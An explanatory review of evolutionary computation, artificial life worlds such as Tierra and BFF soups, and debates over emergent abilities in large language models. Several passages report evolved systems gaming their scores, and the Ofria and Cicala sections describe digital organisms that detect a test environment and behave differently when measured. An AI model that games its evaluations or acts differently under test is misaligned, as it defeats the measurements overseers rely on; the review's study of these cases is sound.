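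The antenna evolved in a simulation and still worked in space, because the simulator modeled the physics of bent wires accurately enough and had no manufacturing defects for a design to exploit. Thompson's circuit evolved in a real chip and came to depend on that particular chip. Simulation is not safe in general either, as Sims's jumpers show.

The antenna was an unforeseen solution, and engineers measured it against a competing antenna, so its value doesn't depend on how surprised anyone was. But it can't design another antenna, so when the orbit changed, people had to rewrite the scoring function and run the search again.

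### The pattern across many laboratories

Lehman and colleagues collected such stories by writing to the field's mailing lists. From 90 submissions they chose 32, which represent the work of more than 50 researchers. Many of them are about flaws in the score or the simulator:

| Task | What evolved |
|---|---|
| Repair a faulty sorting program, scored on whether its output is in order | A program that always returns an empty list |
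| Find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms | All the atoms at the same point in space |
| Stop a landing aircraft without putting too much force on it | Forces so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded zero |
| Win at five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board | A first move so far away that opposing programs ran out of memory and crashed |
| Learn during life which items are food and which are poison | A network that ignored the items and ate every second one, because food and poison always alternated |

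These solutions were unforeseen but disappointing. The search found what scored well, and the designers then discovered that the score did not measure what they wanted. Lehman and colleagues think this is probably the most common way evolution surprises the people who use it.

Charles Ofria's digital organisms came closer to showing an unforeseen capability. Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving faster reproduction. Whenever a mutation occurred, his program paused, measured the mutant's reproduction speed in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. After a while, speeds began to rise anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the surviving organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received those inputs.

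Ofria then randomised the inputs, but organisms evolved that used their speed-raising abilities only some of the time, so some of them passed the test and reproduced faster afterwards. He solved the problem by measuring each organism's speed in the normal environment and comparing it with its ancestors' speed.

Ofria neither asked for nor expected organisms that behave differently under test. But his deletion rule rewarded this behaviour, because an organism that replicated slowly in the test and quickly elsewhere would leave the most descendants. Whether this counts as an unforeseen capability depends on whether we judge it by what the rule rewarded or by what Ofria intended. In either case, it is a single behaviour that helps only against this particular test.

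Lehman and colleagues also describe sound solutions that the experimenters had not considered or had thought impossible. The team working with the six-legged robot assumed that the cell in its map for gaits in which no foot ever touches the ground would stay empty. The search filled it with a gait in which the robot flips onto its back and walks on its elbows. In another experiment, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper so that the arm could only push a box around. The search found a way to hit the box that forced the fingers open and left the box wedged between them.

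Digital organisms that had to follow a trail of nutrients could not sense where it ended. The experimenters expected even the best organism to take one step too many, but one evolved a step counter and stopped exactly at the end. The solution was elegant, but the count would be wrong on a trail of any other length.

In the third group, evolved systems resembled living things. Some simulated soft robots evolved opposing muscles, like the biceps and triceps, and moved like inchworms. Others galloped on long, thin legs with stiff, bone-like material inside. Parasites evolved in one simulated world. In a model called Aevol, populations with higher mutation rates evolved smaller genomes, as microbes do. Even the parts of the genome that code for nothing were smaller, which no theory had predicted. Carole Knibbe, who helped build the model, had thought this result trivial until a colleague told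 her it was a discovery.

These cases support Moravec's point that selection can reach similar forms by separate routes. But part of the resemblance sometimes came from the simulators. The soft robots' designers had provided two kinds of muscle that contract in opposition, as well as stiff and soft supporting tissue, so evolution only had to arrange them.

The collection can't show how often such surprises happen. Its organisers asked for surprising stories and printed what they call a "greatest hits" selection, which leaves out the runs that went as expected or produced nothing. They acknowledge that surprise is subjective and suggest a survey to measure how common it is. Ronald and colleagues recommended writing down expectations beforehand, but few of the experimenters seem to have done so. The elbow-walking robot is effectively an exception, because the grid had a cell for a gait that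 the team considered impossible.

### From surprise to intelligence

A sceptic can explain all of this without mentioning intelligence. People search only a small part of the possible designs, because they prefer ones that they can analyse, and an automatic search also looks in the corners they neglect. One of the stories in Lehman and colleagues supports this well. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light. The textbook solution steers gently left and right, but many evolved robots spun towards the light in loops. The researchers found that spinning takes up a huge region of the search space, while the textbook solution needs a delicate balance and takes up a tiny one. The search had simply found the bigger target. (Spinning also turned out to be more robust, which the researchers had not expected.)

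*What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms* makes a similar distinction. It calls genetic algorithms a superb tool for open-ended exploration but sees no advantage in them for deliberate, long-term design, because the conditions that make adaptation work in nature do not hold in engineering. Designing a mind would seem to be a clear case of long-term design.

But the sceptic's description also fits human inventors, who look where others have not and are remembered for the inventions that worked. John Koza of Stanford University tried to settle the matter by outside standards. He developed genetic programming, which evolves computer programs instead of fixed-length strings, and proposed eight criteria for calling a result "human-competitive". A result gets no credit for having come from a machine, but it can qualify by, for example, matching a patented invention or performing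 competitively in a contest against people.

Koza's system designs an electrical filter by evolving a program that adds components to a trivial circuit and connects them. A simulator scores the finished circuit. One run produced the ladder filter that George Campbell had patented in 1917. In 2003 Koza and his colleagues counted 36 human-competitive results from genetic programming. Of these, 21 duplicated or infringed existing patents, and two were new inventions that the group considered patentable. In 2005 they received a United States patent on evolved designs for industrial controllers.

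A patent is better evidence than an anecdote because an examiner with no stake in the experiment has to decide that the invention would not have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field. Koza's record therefore shows that evolved surprises are more than amusing accidents. Most of his patent-related results were rediscoveries, but engineers had needed ingenuity to find those designs the first time.

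These experiments don't show that anything in them was intelligent in a general sense. Campbell could go on to other problems after inventing his filter, which an evolved filter cannot do. The only candidate for a general problem solver is the search procedure, which with modest changes also produced controllers and antennas. But people chose the components and wrote the fitness function for every new problem. Each run also started again from random programs, so the system was no quicker at its thirtieth problem than at its first. By Chollet's standard, which measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills, the procedure shows little intelligence.

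### The attempt to evolve a brain

In the 1990s, Hugo de Garis set out to evolve something much more general: an artificial brain with a billion neurons. He planned to have it ready by 2001 at ATR, a research institute near Kyoto. Its neural networks would grow inside a three-dimensional grid of simple cells, somewhat like the Game of Life. The genes determined when each growing branch would extend, turn or split, and single-bit signals then travelled along the branches.

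The project was called CAM-Brain, after the cellular automata machine that was to run it. Michael Korkin's company Genobyte built the machine from 72 reconfigurable chips of the same family that Thompson had used. According to its specification, it would evolve a module of about a thousand neurons in roughly a second, growing and testing tens of thousands of candidates in that time. Up to 64,640 modules would then form a brain of about 75 million neurons, roughly as many as a mouse has, to control a robot kitten named Robokoneko.

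No such brain ever controlled the kitten. In 2000, de Garis moved to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels that went bankrupt the following year. He later tried again with cheaper hardware, but he never produced the brain he had planned. Because the project ran out of money and equipment, its failure is only weak evidence that evolution cannot build a brain.

The plan had a deeper problem that more money would not have solved. The machine could evolve modules quickly, but people had to decide what each module should do, write a fitness function for it, and connect it to the others. At one hour per module, 64,640 modules would take one person about 32 years of full-time work, even if somebody already knew what each one should do.

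Hillis described this difficulty in 1996, though he was writing about conventional engineering. He imagined a team dividing a thinking machine into a vision box, a grammar box and so on, then dividing each box into smaller ones for tens of thousands of people to build. He doubted that the brain has such neat divisions, which was one reason he preferred evolution. In CAM-Brain, engineers would still have defined the boxes, and evolution would have designed what went inside them.

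## Whether simulated worlds keep inventing

CAM-Brain would have needed people to write a fitness function for every module. Researchers in artificial life, who study lifelike systems in computers and other artificial media, have tried to do without fitness functions. They build a world in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, so the programs that copy themselves best become more common. If such a world kept producing new forms, intelligence might eventually be one of them, but so far most of these worlds have stopped producing them.

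### Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, the best-known of these worlds. Thomas Ray, a biologist then at the University of Delaware, set aside a block of computer memory with room for 60,000 instructions, which he called the soup. He put a single 80-instruction program, called the ancestor, into it. Ray gave the ancestor only the ability to copy itself. It finds its own beginning and end, subtracts to get its length, reserves a free block of that size, copies itself there one instruction at a time, and sets the copy running.

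After about 400,000 executed instructions, some 375 copies fill most of the soup. A routine called the reaper then starts killing programs to make room. It generally kills the oldest first, but programs that make errors die sooner. Random bit flips and copying errors create variation. The system doesn't score programs, but those that copy themselves faster or live longer leave more descendants.

Ray worked hard to make mutations useful. Almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks the program, so he designed a virtual computer with only 32 instructions. Its programs refer to other pieces of code by a short pattern instead of a numerical address. The computer searches outwards for the nearest matching pattern and continues from there.

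This made it possible for a single flipped bit to create a parasite. The ancestor marks the start of its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and its own end with 1110. If a mutation changes the third digit of the first pattern, the two become identical. The program then stops measuring itself too early, gets a length of 45 instead of 80, and produces a daughter without the copying routine. The daughter can't reproduce alone, but Tierra lets programs run each other's code, though not overwrite it. The daughter's search for a copying routine can therefore lead into a neighbour's code, which then copies the daughter. Because the daughter is short, it also reproduces quickly.

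Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. Some programs of 79 instructions were immune to the 45-instruction parasite, but a 51-instruction parasite evolved that got around this immunity. Hyper-parasites evolved next. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine replaced the parasite's record of its own location and length with the hyper-parasite's, so the parasite copied the hyper-parasite from then on. This drove the parasites to extinction. In the uniform populations that remained, programs evolved that could reproduce only next to others like themselves, and cheats then invaded these groups.

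Ray had not asked for any of these abilities, so Tierra's parasites are better candidates for an unforeseen capability than most results of a search with a fixed target. But the abilities are all ways for a program to get copied. Ray had also chosen to let programs run each other's code, and he knew that the operating system's rules would determine whether relationships such as parasite and host were possible.

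In 1991 Ray called evolution in Tierra open-ended, but he later wrote in *Evolution of Complexity* that Tierra always enters permanent stasis after a long period of rich evolution. The community may become more complex before then, although the individual programs generally don't.

### A network of machines

Ray was sure that a bigger soup would not be enough to solve this. By then he was working at ATR, the home of de Garis's project, and he took the origin of many-celled life as his model. In a large organism, cells specialise as blood, nerve or skin. The equivalent in a program is for threads, parts that run at the same time, to execute different code. Tierra could already use threads to some extent. *Evolving Parallel Computation* reports that self-copying programs improved their fitness through increasing parallelism.

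Network Tierra ran in the background on many computers and paused on each one whenever its owner was using it. The available processing time therefore varied between machines and from hour to hour, which gave programs something to adapt to. Ray's new ancestor had ten threads. Two each copied half of the program, while the other eight each gathered data about a different machine and then jointly chose where to send the offspring.

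Ray measured success by the number of cell types, meaning threads that execute different code. The ancestor had two, and evolution raised this to three by dividing the sensory work between two groups of threads. Ray saw this as a first sign of the kind of change that led to the diversification of animals about 600 million years ago. The third cell type was a very small step for a project with that aim, and he admitted that digital evolution had "a very limited record of accomplishments". Its organisms had never contained more than several thousand bits of genetic information. He also said there was no evidence yet on whether digital evolution's potential was close to that of natural evolution or ten orders of magnitude lower.

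### Measuring whether novelty continues

Ray's change of mind shows how hard it is to tell open-ended evolution from a long and interesting run. Mark Bedau and Norman Packard devised a set of measures for this, called activity statistics. The experimenter first chooses which components to follow, such as genes. Each component has a counter, which goes up for as long as the component persists. The average over all components is:

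$$\bar{A}(t) = \frac{1}{D(t)}\sum_i a_i(t)$$

Here $a_i(t)$ is the counter of component $i$ at time $t$, and $D(t)$ is the number of components present, which also measures diversity. A third statistic measures how quickly new components reach counts too high to be due to chance.

The experimenter runs a "shadow" of the world to find out what chance can explain. In the shadow, programs are born and die as before, but the ones that reproduce are chosen at random. If no gene in the shadow exceeds a count of 200, a gene with a count of 5,000 in the original world has probably persisted because it was useful. This comparison also keeps a stream of random novelties from passing the test.

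A world's activity is bounded if useful new components appear but the totals eventually level off, and unbounded if the totals keep growing. By this test, the fossil record is unbounded, but Holland's simulated ecology, Echo, is not.

Alastair Channon's Geb is a simulated world of agents that move about, fight and reproduce, controlled by neural networks that grow from their genes. In *Passing the ALife test*, Channon reported that Geb's evolutionary activity was unbounded, which made it the first autonomous artificial system to pass the test. He thought it most prudent to look next for weaknesses in the test. His main objection, explained in *Improving and still passing the ALife test*, was to how it corrected for chance in artificial systems. He devised a version that makes the correction separately for each component, and Geb passed that too.

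López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025) object to the statistics themselves in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*. They argue that experimenters choose the components arbitrarily, and that the counters miss cases where an old component takes on a new function. They also report that researchers still disagree about what open-ended evolution is. Some require only continual novelty, while others require complexity to grow without limit.

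The test is still in use. De Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) applied it with genes as the components in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*. Akhtyrchenko, Katsnelson and Ustyuzhanin (2026), in *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence*, propose a different measure, based on how the variety of behaviour in a world changes with the length of time examined. They also use it to select which worlds to run, which brings back a fitness function, though for whole worlds instead of their inhabitants.

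A finite run can show that activity hasn't levelled off yet, but it can't prove that activity is unbounded. Geb's success is also weak evidence of intelligence, because a counter records how long a gene lasted, not what the gene does. A world that kept producing only new ways to fight could pass the test.

### Replicators from random bytes

Ray wrote Tierra's ancestor by hand. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) tests whether self-replicators appear without a handwritten ancestor. Its programs use BFF, a language whose ten instructions move two pointers along a tape, add or subtract one from a byte, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and repeat a section of code. The tape holds both the program and its data, so a program can overwrite itself while it runs.

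The procedure is simple:

1. Fill 131,072 tapes with 64 random bytes each. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, so a tape contains two or three instructions on average.
2. Choose two tapes at random, join them into one tape of 128 bytes, and run it as a single program, stopping after 8,192 characters at the latest.
3. Cut the result in half, put both halves back, and repeat.

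The system has no fitness function and never copies or deletes a tape. But if the first tape happens to contain code that copies its own 64 bytes onto the second, two copies go back into the soup. Each can then copy itself onto its next partner.

To detect this, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues measured how much of the soup's order comes from relations between bytes. They calculated the information per byte expected from byte frequencies alone, then subtracted the compressed size per byte. Random bytes carry 8 bits each and do not compress, so they score about 0. If copies of one tape with 64 different bytes fill the soup, the frequencies give 6 bits per byte, but the soup compresses to almost nothing, so the score is close to 6.

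Replicators took over in 40 percent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs (rounds of pairings). The experimenters attached an invisible label to every byte, which let them trace the first replicator in a run. One replicator was a palindrome, so copying itself backwards still produced an accurate copy. Replicators also arose in other languages, including the machine code of the Z80, a real microprocessor from the 1970s. They did not arise in a minimal language called SUBLEQ, where the shortest hand-written replicators are much longer than in the other languages.

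Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that in most of their set-ups, replicators arose mainly from programs modifying themselves and one another, and less from random mutation. This fits the theory that novelty comes from mergers, which Agüera y Arcas later defended in his book.

### The same group's reassessment

Two years later, the group withdrew much of this conclusion. The original study could detect replicators only after they had taken over. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), including Agüera y Arcas, built a detector that tests individual programs. It runs a program next to random bytes, runs the resulting copy next to new random bytes, and continues for five generations in several parallel trials. A program counts as a replicator if at least 48 of its 64 bytes are copied reliably.

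The group could now compare the soup with plain random sampling, in which programs never meet:

| Source of programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Soup of interacting programs | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, with the frequencies found in the soup shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
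| The same, with the byte value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The last method needs about a fiftieth as many programs as the soup. (Knierim and colleagues report a factor of 25, apparently because they divided the soup's 2.5 million interactions by 94,000, but each interaction produces two programs.) The value 64 helps because it can set the two pointers exactly one tape length apart, as a copying program needs.

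People put this knowledge into the other methods by hand, and the soup does beat the one method in the table that uses none. But the other methods need very little. Flipping a coin to decide whether each byte will be an instruction is enough to beat the soup by a factor of eleven.

Sampling also replaces every byte each time, while the soup changes only one or two bytes in a hundred per interaction. So Knierim and colleagues tried mutating existing programs at about the soup's rate. With the best set of byte frequencies, this needed between 500,000 and 2 million programs, still fewer than the soup did. With all bytes equally likely, it needed at least 200 million.

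The group also tested whether mergers were essential for replicators to appear. It defined a merger as a copy of two or more neighbouring bytes that had not been copied together before, and cancelled any interaction that built more than a set number of mergers on one another. Replicators still appeared, with only a modest delay unless the limit was very strict, but they no longer took over the soup.

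So interaction between programs lets a replicator spread, which random sampling could never do, but it isn't an especially good way to find one. The first replicator also seems to appear long before the takeover. In a soup of 131,072 programs, 2.5 million interactions take only about 38 epochs, while a takeover in the 2024 study often needed thousands. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different variants of BFF, but it suggests that many early replicators die out.

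This is a setback for the theory of mergers but does not refute it. Knierim and colleagues still believe that recombination is powerful in biology, but they no longer consider the soup a good model of it, and they call finding a better one an open problem. Their experiment also went no further than copying, while the theory's more interesting claim is about what replicators can do after they join together.

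### Programs that copy and calculate

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, gave such programs a task besides copying themselves. They started with 524,288 (2^19) random 32-byte Z80 programs and divided them among 32 niches. Each niche had its own polynomial to calculate, such as x² + 3x. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so a program has to multiply by repeated addition.

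In every epoch, each program has a 1 in 64 chance of getting a new random byte. The system then gives it three inputs between 0 and 15 and checks its answers. A program that fails has a 30 percent chance of meeting a partner. One that passes has a chance of up to 100 percent, falling to 70 percent if it uses all 512 allowed steps. The partner is a neighbour 95 percent of the time and otherwise from anywhere in the population. The system joins the two programs and runs them, as in the earlier soup. Passing therefore only makes a program more likely to meet a partner, which doesn't benefit a program that can't copy itself.

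Copying and calculating evolved together over a million epochs, but the first replicators left no room for calculations. Their long chain of instructions, each copying two bytes, filled the entire program. As they spread, the number of solved tasks fell. Later replicators needed only a few bytes for copying because they used LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block. Programs filled the remaining space with calculations, and the number of solved tasks rose. The tasks sped up the shift to compact replicators because these could win more encounters with other programs.

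When the experimenters removed LDIR and the instructions most like it, programs evolved a copying loop from a simpler instruction. The loop consistently took over when the programs were given tasks, but had not done so after ten million epochs without them.

As a side effect of the penalty for running time, programs in a minority of runs evolved to behave differently under test, as Ofria's organisms had. One memory register held the input during a test and zero during a meeting. These programs checked the register and stopped early when it was not zero, so they saved time in tests and still copied themselves in meetings.

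The clearest result is that niches that exchanged no programs solved nothing harder than linear functions. Cicala and colleagues also gave each task a separate population of 524,288 programs, 32 times as many as a niche had. These populations solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, all among the simplest, and partial credit for nearly right answers made no significant difference. Niches that exchanged programs did far better, though too much exchange also hurt them.

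Solutions to easy tasks served as stepping stones to harder ones. The experimenters traced which niches usually seeded which others, then trained whole populations on one task after another in that order. These populations did markedly better on quadratic and cubic functions than populations trained in order from easy to hard.

However, evolving the copying mechanism didn't help programs solve the tasks. In a control experiment, the system copied programs automatically, which left all 32 bytes free for calculation, and these programs solved more of the hard tasks. The self-copying programs reached the same solutions in more varied ways.

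These programs are very far from intelligence. Each task has only sixteen inputs and each answer is a single byte, so a list of all the correct answers would fit in sixteen bytes, half the length of a program. A program has 256 bits, and Baum's estimate for the program in human DNA is about 300,000 times larger. Each solver handles only one polynomial and cannot learn another.

The population as a whole shows a faint sign of more general problem solving. Solving one task made others easier to solve, whereas Koza's system started from scratch on every problem. But all the tasks came from one narrow family that people had chosen, so this is still far from general problem solving. Cicala and colleagues report a ceiling on complexity, which they attribute to the 32-byte limit and the programs' inability to cooperate. Raising the number of niches to 64 did produce solvers for sixth-degree polynomials.

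### A world without a size limit

If fixed-length programs limit what can evolve, one remedy is to let the evolving things grow. Hiroki Sayama began a family of models based on this idea, called Hash Chemistry. *Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) reviews these models and extends the latest one.

The world is a square grid whose cells are either empty or hold a particle. Particles come in many types, 1,000 in the standard version, and any connected group of them counts as an individual. The program picks two occupied cells at random, finds the groups they belong to, and scores each group with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns an input of any size into an arbitrary-looking number. It then copies the higher-scoring group over the other, with some random deaths and mutations. Since the function can score a group of any size, there's always a larger group that might score higher.

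The outcome depended on the size of the grid. On grids up to about 300 cells wide, groups stayed at two or three cells on average for all 20,000 steps, yet the number of different groups that had ever reproduced kept rising. Continual novelty therefore doesn't require growing complexity. With 1,000 types of particle, there are about 20 billion ways to make a group of three, so new ones can keep appearing for a very long time.

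On larger grids, groups in about half the runs suddenly grew to thousands of cells, and a single group came to dominate. But they didn't grow because large groups scored better. A group of $s$ cells, in a world with $N$ occupied cells, takes part in a contest with probability

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{s}{N}\right)^2$$

A group that has 10 percent of the cells therefore enters 19 percent of the contests, and each contest is a chance to be copied and grow further. On small grids, the edges cut off growing groups before runaway growth could start. When Horiguchi and Sayama joined opposite edges, runaway growth occurred in 29 of 30 runs, on small grids as well as large ones, and the winning group filled about 65 percent of the grid.

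Allowing groups to compete only with nearby groups made them larger. Making some results depend on which two groups met produced more variety, because no group could then beat all the others, as in rock, paper, scissors.

The hash function removes the ceiling, but it also gives similar groups unrelated scores, much like the shuffled landscapes of the no-free-lunch theorems. This makes it hard for anything like skill to accumulate. Horiguchi and Sayama regard the hash function as a stand-in and suggest replacing it with something richer, such as a language model.

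### Evolution on a wafer

The other way to lift the ceiling is to use much more hardware. In *Trust, but Verify*, Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and colleagues (2026) ran evolution on the Wafer-Scale Engine, a Cerebras chip designed for training neural networks. Its latest version has 883,350 processors, each with 48 kilobytes of memory and direct links only to its neighbours. This layout suits an island model, with one island per processor.

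In one experiment, 226 million agents evolved for 5 million generations in about ten minutes, with roughly 10^15 births. The population was some 600,000 times as large as the one that first filled Tierra's soup. At 8,750 generations a second, a billion generations would take only 32 hours, so having to run generations one after another is a less severe limit than it seems when every test takes a second. The agents ran this fast because they did almost nothing. They were dummies for testing a method of reconstructing family trees, in which each genome carries a 64-bit record that descendants inherit and add to.

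Moreno and colleagues measured how well this method worked when they could read out only a small sample of the genomes. It still worked when a hardware fault corrupted some of the data, and it revealed an unsuspected error that made migration slightly favour one direction, so that lineages kept drifting from the bottom of the chip to the top. In a second project, genes that raise the mutation rate could temporarily spread to as much as 99.9 percent of a population, even when they did not reliably become permanent.

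Neither project looked for new abilities, so they don't settle whether scale would help. Moreno and colleagues are hopeful, noting that neural networks also turned out to have been held back by a lack of computing power. Ray expected a larger soup to stall like the small one if nothing else changed. The chip now makes it possible to test this, since its 44 gigabytes of memory could hold several hundred thousand soups the size of the original Tierra, with the small amount of migration between them that Cicala's niches needed.

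## New abilities in large networks and in populations of agents

Large neural networks are the strongest evidence so far that scale can produce abilities nobody planned. But they learn by gradient descent, so they are only indirect evidence about evolution.

### Abilities that appear with size

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text. As models grow and train on more text, their average prediction error falls so regularly that engineers can forecast a large model's error from small models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects tasks on which performance did not follow such a regular trend. It calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not.

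OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until the computation used to train them reached about 2 × 10^22 floating-point operations (FLOP), when scores rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed 10^23 FLOP. Some techniques also work only in large models. For example, prompting a model to write out its intermediate steps helped with mathematical word problems only in models trained with about 10^23 FLOP or more.

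Experts can misjudge what larger networks will be able to do. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing when given one example. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and proposed a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat guessing without any such change, using 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute.

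These abilities are better candidates for unforeseen capabilities than most evolved systems have produced, because the training objective specifies neither arithmetic nor word meanings. But the training text is full of both, and the objective indirectly rewards addition because a model that can add will predict the end of "127 + 305 =" better than one that can't. Wei and colleagues also warn that the size at which an ability appears is not fixed, since better training data can produce it in smaller models.

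### How a metric can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct token, falls smoothly as the number of parameters $N$ grows. If an answer has $L$ tokens and counts only when all of them are right, then

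$$p(N) = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}\right), \qquad \text{accuracy}(N) \approx p(N)^{L}$$

Here $p(N)$ is the chance that a single token is right, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants, with $\alpha$ negative so that the loss falls. The second formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which is only roughly true.

In the following made-up example, the loss is 1.6 at 100 million parameters and halves with every tenfold increase in size:

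| Parameters | Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens out of five | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 20% | 4.0 | 0.03% |
| 1 billion | 45% | 2.8 | 1.8% |
| 10 billion | 67% | 1.6 | 14% |
| 100 billion | 82% | 0.9 | 37% |
| 1 trillion | 90% | 0.5 | 61% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the last column stays near zero at first and then climbs. On a test with 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero, so it would seem to lack an ability that the larger models have.

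Real figures behave similarly. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, cite results for three-digit addition, where models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters got 1, 8 and 80 percent of the answers right. If every answer had three digits and the errors were independent, the chance of getting each digit right would be about 22, 43 and 93 percent. Relative to the growth in size, the second rise is no faster than the first. (This is a simplification, since some sums have four digits and GPT-3 does not process numbers digit by digit.)

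Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens instead of fully correct answers, the jumps disappeared. When they kept the strict score but used many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives no partial credit. Finally, they created a jump in a small image-reconstruction network by counting only the images whose error fell below a cutoff.

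This is strong evidence that many jumps are less sudden than they look. But someone who needs a correct sum still cares about the last column of the table, and a smooth curve drawn afterwards doesn't show that anyone foresaw the ability. Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not claiming that large models can't have emergent abilities.

### Jumps that remain

Some jumps in ability still appear when the metric is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that scores on two large multiple-choice tests start to improve when the training loss falls below a certain point. This also happens with metrics that give credit for assigning more probability to the right answer.

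A small network may also be unable to do a task at all. Nearly all language models are transformers, which are networks made of a stack of layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve only if it has enough layers, even under lenient scoring.

Chance in training explains other jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models differed in size and in their random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training data. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, one for models that could add the longer numbers and one for models that mostly couldn't. The clusters remained when the researchers measured loss instead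 of accuracy.

As the models grew, the share of runs in the successful cluster rose gradually. Researchers usually train only one large model of each size, so they don't see this gradual rise. If 20 percent of runs succeed at one size and 80 percent at the next, a researcher who trains one model of each size has a 64 percent chance of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed. That result would look like a sudden new ability, although only the probability of success had changed. Models with too few layers never succeeded, so there was also a real threshold.

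*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside a network when an ability appears. The study used Pythia, a family of small language models with published snapshots from throughout training. In one test, the models had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to do this, but some smaller ones never did. The models that learned it did so abruptly and at different times, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

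The change took place in the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to use for the next prediction. The task required two kinds of head to work together, one that attends to the previous token and one that copies. When the experimenters put the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump into the snapshot from just before it, that snapshot gained most of the ability.

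Baherwani and colleagues also trained transformers on a parity task, where each answer depends on whether an odd number of three particular bits out of sixteen are 1. Training stalled for long periods, then improved suddenly each time the network found the right bits for another answer. When they biased the attention heads towards the right bits, the network learned the task almost at once. Valiant proved that evolution cannot learn general parity rules efficiently from a total score. Gradient descent uses much more information than a total score, but here it also went through long periods with little improvement.

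### Whether anyone can forecast an ability

Attempts to forecast how performance changes with scale have had mixed results. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39 percent). On the others, it got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, or showed no clear trend. The pattern could also change with details of the setup, such as the number of answer choices.

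Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) had more success with a different question in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They estimated the score that only 2 percent of models would exceed after a given amount of initial training, rather than predicting one model's score. They fitted this limit to older models and checked it on newer ones. It held well on four of six tests, but newer models kept exceeding it in mathematics. The checks covered only the range of training computation that the older and newer models shared, so they provide little evidence about models far larger than any yet built.

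Changes inside a network may give earlier warning of a new ability. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) followed the copying ability through the training of several Pythia models. After about a billion tokens, the heads that attend to the previous token had reached ten times their initial score, while the copying heads had barely begun to form. By the next public snapshot, the copying heads had formed and the models could copy, though the smallest model later partly lost the ability. The method worked because earlier research had identified which heads to watch, and nobody has similar guidance for most abilities.

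These forecasts can only show when a model will pass an existing test, and an ability that nobody has thought of has no test. Good forecasts would therefore make fewer known abilities surprising, but they would not rule out unforeseen ones.

### The knowledge that goes in

Krakauer and colleagues object to calling new abilities emergent merely because they are sudden or surprising. They distinguish two kinds of emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, simple parts that are all alike produce complex behaviour, as molecules produce the flow of a fluid. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system extracts structure from a complex environment, as brains and language models do. Anyone who claims knowledge-in emergence has to show that the system has formed a compact internal description of its environment and uses it.

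Krakauer and colleagues' best example is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the model, although it had never been given one. A later study described this representation as many separate rules of thumb, which would make it less compact than it first seemed. Krakauer and colleagues therefore consider the evidence incomplete even for this example.

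Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish capability from intelligence. A calculator is very capable at arithmetic but can't apply its methods to anything else. People can take an idea such as the inverse square law and use it for gravity, light and sound. To them, intelligence means doing more with less, and they think language models do more with more. Their view is close to Chollet's, that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns.

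The point about knowledge matters most for unforeseen intelligence, because the more people have already written about the world, the less a model trained on that writing has to discover. In Hillis's terms, large language models have been inoculated with human knowledge on a huge scale.

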